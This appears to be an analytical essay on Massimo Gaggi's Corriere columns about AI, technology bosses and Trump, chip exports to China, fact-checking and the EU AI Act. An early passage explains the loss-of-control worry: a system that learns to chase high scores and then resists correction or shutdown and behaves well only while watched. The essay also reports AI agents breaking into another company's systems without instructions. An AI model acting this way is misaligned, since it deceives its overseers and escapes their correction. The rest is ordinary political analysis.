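The most explicit column, *Silicon Valley, i big in ginocchio da Donald* (Gaggi, 2025), was published on 9 January 2025 and is mainly about technology bosses who courted Donald Trump. Gaggi also mentions the debate over whether technology could make parliaments obsolete. He responds that since nobody wants "un'umanità schiavizzata dalle macchine" (a humanity enslaved by machines), there will clearly always be human beings, with their prejudices and their capacity to build and destroy, who hold the immense power to direct technology.

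This is one sentence in a political column, and Gaggi may not have meant it as a reply to AI researchers. He reasons that because nobody wants something, it won't happen, but many things happen that nobody wants, such as the financial crisis of 2008. A closer example is Twitter, which Williams didn't intend to make public life worse. Gaggi had quoted his regret little more than a year earlier.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly imagine an accident, which wouldn't require anyone to want humanity enslaved. Developers train a modern system by rewarding good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can test what it does much more easily than they can find out what it has learned to aim for. It may, for instance, learn to aim for high scores when its developers wanted it to do the task well. A system that plans far enough ahead would then have a reason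 to resist being corrected or switched off, because either would stop it from reaching its aim. It would also have a reason to behave well while people were watching. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, decided to work entirely on AI's risks after seeing ChatGPT, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio tra i padri dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). He asks whether you would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is apt because a plane can crash even though everyone on board wants it to land. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without instructions to do so. Startmag's *Is AI rebelling?* collected the international reaction.

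People might also give up control gradually and on purpose. A company that lets software make decisions can move faster than one that waits for a manager's approval, and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. Gaggi had described this kind of pressure in the Dall-E 2 story, where the more careful company lost users to less careful ones.

Riccardo Luna, another journalist at Corriere, does not share Gaggi's confidence. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025) names him among the signatories of an appeal to ban AI that surpasses human abilities. The appeal lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to possible human extinction.

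Roberto Cingolani, a physicist and former Italian minister, takes a view similar to Gaggi's. In *Roberto Cingolani*, a September 2026 interview by Ucciero, he says that AI has neither the instinct nor the ambition to dominate the world, and that the problem is who uses it. This doesn't answer the researchers, because the accident they fear doesn't require ambition. But there is a good case for paying attention to the people in charge. Every failure in Gaggi's May 2024 column was a decision by Altman or his company, including the decision to break up the team that studied loss of control. And an AI that obeyed perfectly would make whoever commanded it more powerful, a danger that better engineering alone can't remove.

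Bengio worries about both. Rullo cites Bengio's 2023 article in connection with proposals for a nonprofit, independent of governments, that would develop AI under the control of a global institution such as the United Nations. The aim is to keep power from ending up with a few companies or rich countries. The nonprofit would be much like the OpenAI of 2015, but with the outside supervision that Gaggi found missing.

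## Political power, regulation and China

On 9 January 2025, eleven days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Gaggi compared Silicon Valley's bosses to the Magi, taking gifts for the ceremony to Trump's Florida residence. Mark Zuckerberg had just announced the end of fact-checking on Meta's networks, in line with his rival Elon Musk's network, X. Gaggi writes that these companies had felt free to ignore politics for decades. After Microsoft's first antitrust troubles, they learned diplomacy, opened offices in Washington and built well-funded lobbies. He asked why they were now submitting to Trump.

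### Why the bosses knelt

Gaggi offers three explanations without quite settling on one. The simplest is self-interest. Jeff Bezos feared reprisals and wanted contracts for his space company, Blue Origin. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he used his networks to help Kamala Harris, and Google faced a break-up over its search monopoly. Gaggi then asks whether the bosses feared Musk even more than Trump, since Musk was quarrelling with several of them and hoped to be a kind of co-president. The last explanation is ambition. The bosses "probably" believe, like Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, that AI will transform politics as it has transformed production, and they want to help direct that change. JD Vance would lead it, vigorous but "ben sorvegliato" (well supervised).

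Self-interest is a good explanation for the visits, but they achieved less than the bosses may have hoped. Meta still went on trial in April 2025, in a case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Trump's officials did not give up the case, and Meta won only when a judge ruled in its favour in November. Gaggi blames Google's troubles on Biden's authorities, which is only partly right, because Trump's first administration brought the search case in 2020. His second kept asking the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused.

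Events fit less well with the idea that the bosses feared Musk most. Numerico (2025) recounts in *I tycoon sono allergici alle regole* that, within days of the inauguration, Trump's technology backers were fighting on X about Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres involving OpenAI and Oracle. Musk said the money wasn't there. But Sam Altman, whom Musk was suing, had already launched the plan at the White House with Trump beside him.

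Musk still looked powerful that spring. From 1 April Corriere gave readers a free booklet by Gaggi, *Chi è veramente Musk* ("Who Musk really is"), and MOW's *Davvero il governo italiano può fidarsi di Elon Musk* recommended it to anyone wondering how such a man had become the president's right hand. Two months later Musk left the government and attacked Trump's budget bill, and the two traded insults in public. Zuckerberg, Altman and Apple's Tim Cook still dined at the White House in September 2025, without Musk, which suggests that fear of him was not what had been driving them towards Trump.

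The break didn't last. Musk went with Trump on his state visit to China in May 2026, along with Cook and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, according to Il Foglio's *Imperi digitali* (2026).

Ambition is the hardest motive to test, because a boss who wants softer rules for his own products and one who thinks parliaments are obsolete would both have gone to Florida. Gaggi gives Thiel, Andreessen and Musk as examples of people who think parliaments are obsolete, but he gives no evidence that Bezos or Zuckerberg agrees.

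After the inauguration, Polito (2025), another Corriere columnist, asked in *Le nuvole del potere* whether believers in liberal democracy should fear the pardoned rioters of 6 January 2021 or the billionaires lined up at the ceremony, and chose the billionaires. Gaggi had seen these men as kneeling, but Polito saw something more frightening, a display of the will to power. Events over the following year fit Gaggi's image better, since even the richest of them ended up back in Trump's delegation after defying him.

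By June 2026 Gaggi thought the technology bosses had serious competition on the American right. In *US 2028*, Gaggi (2026) asks who will prevail after Trump, the "tecno-oligarchi" around Thiel and Musk or the Christian nationalists, some of whom want biblical precepts placed above human law. Drawing on a book by the journalist Mattia Ferraresi, he links the first group to Curtis Yarvin, a writer who would replace American democracy with an absolute monarch governing like a chief executive with the help of AI. He links the second to the pastor Douglas Wilson, who advocates theocracy. Gaggi counts Vance among Yarvin's followers, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth and budget director Russell Vought among Wilson's admirers.

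The word "followers" may be too strong. Vance has cited Yarvin approvingly, but that doesn't commit him to monarchy. Still, the column corrects a weakness in the earlier one, which described Vance as in charge with only technologists watching over him.

### Success by closeness to power

In the January column Gaggi also wrote that American capitalism might lose its character if companies began to succeed through closeness to political power instead of efficiency and innovation. He added that Thiel's defence of "creative monopolies", which Gaggi had already criticised in *Homo premium*, would make this worse.

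Nvidia is a good test because nobody doubts its efficiency. It designs the chips on which most companies train their AI models, and in autumn 2025 it became the first company in the world worth $5 trillion. But in April 2025 the administration stopped it from selling its H20 chip to China. Huang had to lobby Trump personally to change his mind, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to the commerce secretary that the reversal was "a strategic misstep". In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China, and later that month the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

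Gaggi had this kind of bargain in mind. Efficiency still mattered, since Huang got his hearing partly because his chips were the best, but an excellent company now also needed access to the president. The article *Usa-Cina, la battaglia corre sul chip* describes the United States and China as two different kinds of "statalismo", or state-led economy.

Musk's case is more mixed. The Italian entrepreneur Francesco Micheli, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The meeting*, thought that Musk's wealth grew as soon as Trump co-opted him, then fell with his companies' shares. During their quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Officials reviewed those of his rocket company, SpaceX, and decided that the government couldn't do without most of them, the Wall Street Journal reported. In this instance, technical superiority protected SpaceX after Musk had lost the president's favour.

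### AI "made in China"

Gaggi had been worried about China since at least 2018. The heading of a four-page section in *Homo premium* refers to AI becoming "made in China" and to the alarm raised by Ian Bremmer, the American political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Gaggi probably meant something close to the "global tech cold war" that Eurasia Group listed among the year's main risks in January 2018, weeks before the book went to press. The next heading puts Italy "on the other shore", among countries that will sell their data to stay afloat.

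The alarm was reasonable. Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though they trail the strongest American models by some months. Washington has tried to slow China down by withholding chips, citing the risk of giving it a military advantage, but Huang thinks this backfires. In EnSegundos' *China va a ganar la carrera de la IA* (2025), he warns that China will win the race, then adds that it is vital for America to win by staying ahead and attracting developers from around the world. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, because the White House still wouldn't let him sell Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced type of chip at the time, to China.

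But Beijing was also trying to end the dependence that Huang wanted to preserve. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China enjoins tech firms not to buy Nvidia AI chips*. Huang said he was disappointed and would discuss it with Trump, but Trump's support was of little use against a Chinese regulator. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (2025) described the order as a sign of progress and "newfound confidence" in China's own industry.

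That confidence had limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek tuned its new models to run on Huawei chips but kept using Nvidia's H20 for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's for running finished models, which is less demanding. Paolo Benanti, the friar whose book Gaggi reviewed in 2026, has followed the same contest. Seattle University's *China's Homegrown Advantage* presents his work on it and cites Huang's estimate that a $50 billion Chinese market is now "effectively closed" to American suppliers.

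The argument has since moved to Congress. *Why America Must Keep Watch on China's Chip Production*, by the campaign group Bull Moose Project, reports that chip sales were a key part of Trump's 2026 trip to China and backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports. If Gaggi is right to worry about closeness to power, a law with published criteria would be better than decisions that depend on who last spoke to the president, whether or not one thinks the chips should be exported.

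### Fact-checking and the quarrel with Europe

The other consequence in the January column concerned information. Gaggi writes that newspapers and later broadcasters shaped democratic debate for two hundred years, until social media developed without rules and displaced them. Politicians failed to intervene, so the companies set the only limits. These were often debatable, but the companies at least recognised a need to filter out slander, hatred and obvious falsehoods. In Gaggi's view, Zuckerberg's decision permanently ended fact-checking in the United States and made it easier for Trump to control information.

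In February 2023 Gaggi had written that self-regulation is not enough, but now he regretted losing it. The two views are consistent, because Meta had shown the weakness he meant, that a company can drop its own limits as soon as the political climate changes.

He overstates the rest a little. Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States but kept the programme in other countries, and American fact-checkers went on publishing elsewhere. Meta replaced the US programme with a system like X's, in which users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. These corrections tend to appear late or not at all. The change lets false claims from anyone spread more easily, but it doesn't give Trump control over what people read.

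Gaggi ended the column by predicting a greater risk of conflict between the United States and Europe over rules for the web, in addition to their disputes over NATO and tariffs. He was right, but this was easy to predict after Zuckerberg's announcement that he was ending fact-checking. In it, Zuckerberg accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" and said he would work with Trump to resist governments that pushed for it.

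Key4biz, an Italian news site on digital policy, reported that by July 2025 European digital law had become an issue in the tariff talks and that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, was insisting it was not negotiable. In December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law.

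### "Mai una legge"

Gaggi writes that Congress questioned Zuckerberg on live television about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, and that everybody called regulation indispensable, "ma mai una legge" (but never a law). He writes that Europe, "a differenza dell'America" (unlike America), adopted rules.

His claim is wrong if taken literally. Congress passed a law in April 2024 forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, and in May 2025 it made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI. But it has passed no general law on privacy or AI, which is presumably what he meant. President Biden relied on an executive order, which his successor could cancel, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which described Biden's restrictions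 as "obstacles to American innovation", as De Angelis (2025) reported in *Il Far West di Trump, l'offensiva della Cina*, an article in Corriere's cultural supplement.

Gaggi leaves the states out of his contrast. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The dispute would have suited Gaggi's theme, since most of the large AI companies also didn't want states to regulate AI.

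The European rules Gaggi had in mind in his January 2025 column were mainly those for social networks. Neither that column nor his 2026 review of Benanti's book names the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Scorza and Massimi note in *AI Act*. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and some do not apply yet. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 in most cases.

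The main objection to the AI Act is that it burdens European companies that are already behind. In July 2025 the heads of 44 large European firms asked for a halt, and the Swedish prime minister, who called the Act confusing, wanted a pause. Economists and lawyers had complained about the drafting earlier. In *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) accept that AI needs some regulation but call the text long, tortuous and full of ambiguities, more like a law that leaves the real decisions to others.

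Vague rules hurt small companies most, because large companies can afford lawyers to interpret the rules. The European institutions seem to accept part of this, since an official overview from the Consiglio regionale dell'Umbria (2025) lists helping small and medium-sized firms apply the Act among the aims of EU policy.

But the AI Act also binds American companies that sell in Europe, so it doesn't disadvantage only European ones. And Europe was behind in AI well before 2024, partly because it lacked capital and computing power. Delay may be sensible where the technical standards that companies need aren't ready, but it won't create a European company comparable to Nvidia. Gaggi's general preference for law over promises doesn't settle how much regulation is too much, and a reader who shares it could still think the Act is badly made.

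### Power that nobody sees

Gaggi returned to the politics of technology on 19 June 2026 in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, his review of Benanti's *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"). Benanti trained as an engineer before turning to philosophy and ethics. He chairs the Italian government's commission on AI and information, so he advises some of the people he asks to act.

Benanti mainly argues that power, once visible in monarchs, states and institutions, is now disembodied in a network or an algorithm, where it shapes our opinions, habits and even our identity. He therefore holds that AI is not neutral. Recommendation algorithms and personalised filters, in his view, extract value from citizens and organise what he calls "social immaturity". He also finds it paradoxical that the companies that boasted of freeing computing from IBM's mainframes now preside over a much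 deeper concentration of power. IBM's machines ran only the operations of companies and governments, while today's platforms control basic parts of daily life for billions of people. He wants politics to put ethics "at the heart of every algorithm".

Gaggi's own contribution is smaller. He finds the historical chapters much more straightforward than the philosophical ones, which run from Saint-Simon to Byung-Chul Han. He reminds readers that they must learn to use AI's potential as well as defend themselves against the technology. He also connects the book with an appeal by Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, who had told journalism students that AI needed moral awareness and rules.

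Benanti's account of hidden influence is plausible but hard to measure, and one large experiment should make readers cautious about it. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. After three months, the users had spent less time on the platforms and seen different content, but their political attitudes had barely changed. Benanti could reply that the experiment missed the deeper effect, because three months is short and the participants still lived in a society full of algorithms, but he would then need to say what evidence could show that effect.

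The book is also in some tension with Gaggi's column of January 2025, which held that people would always direct the machines and that power lay with well-known figures, most of them at Mar-a-Lago. The two views are compatible if the algorithm is a tool of the "four or five" companies that the review says dominate AI. On that reading, the remedy lies more in competition law and the courts, which Gaggi had accused America of neglecting, than in building ethics into each algorithm.

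### What Corriere's readers were getting

Gaggi's columns appeared alongside much other writing about AI, most of it positive. *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026), a study for the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center, examined 563 articles printed between 1 May and 15 August 2024 in Corriere, La Repubblica, the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore and the conservative Il Giornale. Carrer and Chiusi recorded by hand where each article appeared, which companies and people it mentioned, and its dominant frame, the angle from which it presented AI.

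They found hardly any real debate about the AI Act. Writers and interviewees kept asking for "rules" as if a detailed law didn't exist, and when they mentioned the Act, it was mostly as an obstacle to innovation. The articles presented benefits as real, naming products and start-ups, while risks were usually hypothetical or philosophical. Only 141 of the articles mentioned effects on work, 17 the climate and 16 war.

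The economic pages carried 38% of the 200 Corriere items, and the companies named most often were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Regulation and rules appeared 22 times among the keywords, and the AI Act seven times. Carrer and Chiusi found no voices of people harmed by AI, and only one article on the failings of systems that claim to recognise emotions. Some of the "real" benefits were themselves forecasts, such as an entrepreneur's prediction of 300,000 new jobs.

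The study has weaknesses. Carrer and Chiusi admit that they chose the period for practical reasons, and fuller debate may have come at other times. They describe it as the months after the Act took effect, but the Corriere sample ends on 3 July, four weeks before that date. They leave out supplements and anything published only online. They also dismiss fears of human extinction as abstruse theorems, which affects what they count as a real risk. Many AI researchers would dispute that judgement.

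Gaggi appears once in the Corriere chapter, in a footnote, as an exception. In an editorial that Carrer and Chiusi don't name or date, he apparently argued that existential risks were a thing of the past and that people should worry about less apocalyptic but more real ones, such as the synthesis of new viruses and disinformation. This is the clearest statement of his view on catastrophe, though it is second-hand. Separating new viruses from existential risks is odd, because a virus made with AI's help could kill on an enormous scale, which is why many of the people who worry about extinction rank it among their main concerns.

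The study covers the newspaper as a whole, and most of Gaggi's pieces on technology fall outside its dates, but the comparison is still useful. His May 2024 column on Altman falls within the period studied and describes actual harm to an actress, to the makers of YouTube videos and to employees pressed into silence. Copyright infringement, though, is the one real danger that the newspapers covered well, since it threatened them too. Like the rest of the paper, he takes most of his subjects from a handful of American companies. His interest in democracy and the concentration of power sets him apart from the business pages. But he ended the Benanti review with Mattarella's appeal for rules and did not mention the AI Act, which had come into force almost two years earlier. Carrer and Chiusi had criticised the others for the same thing.
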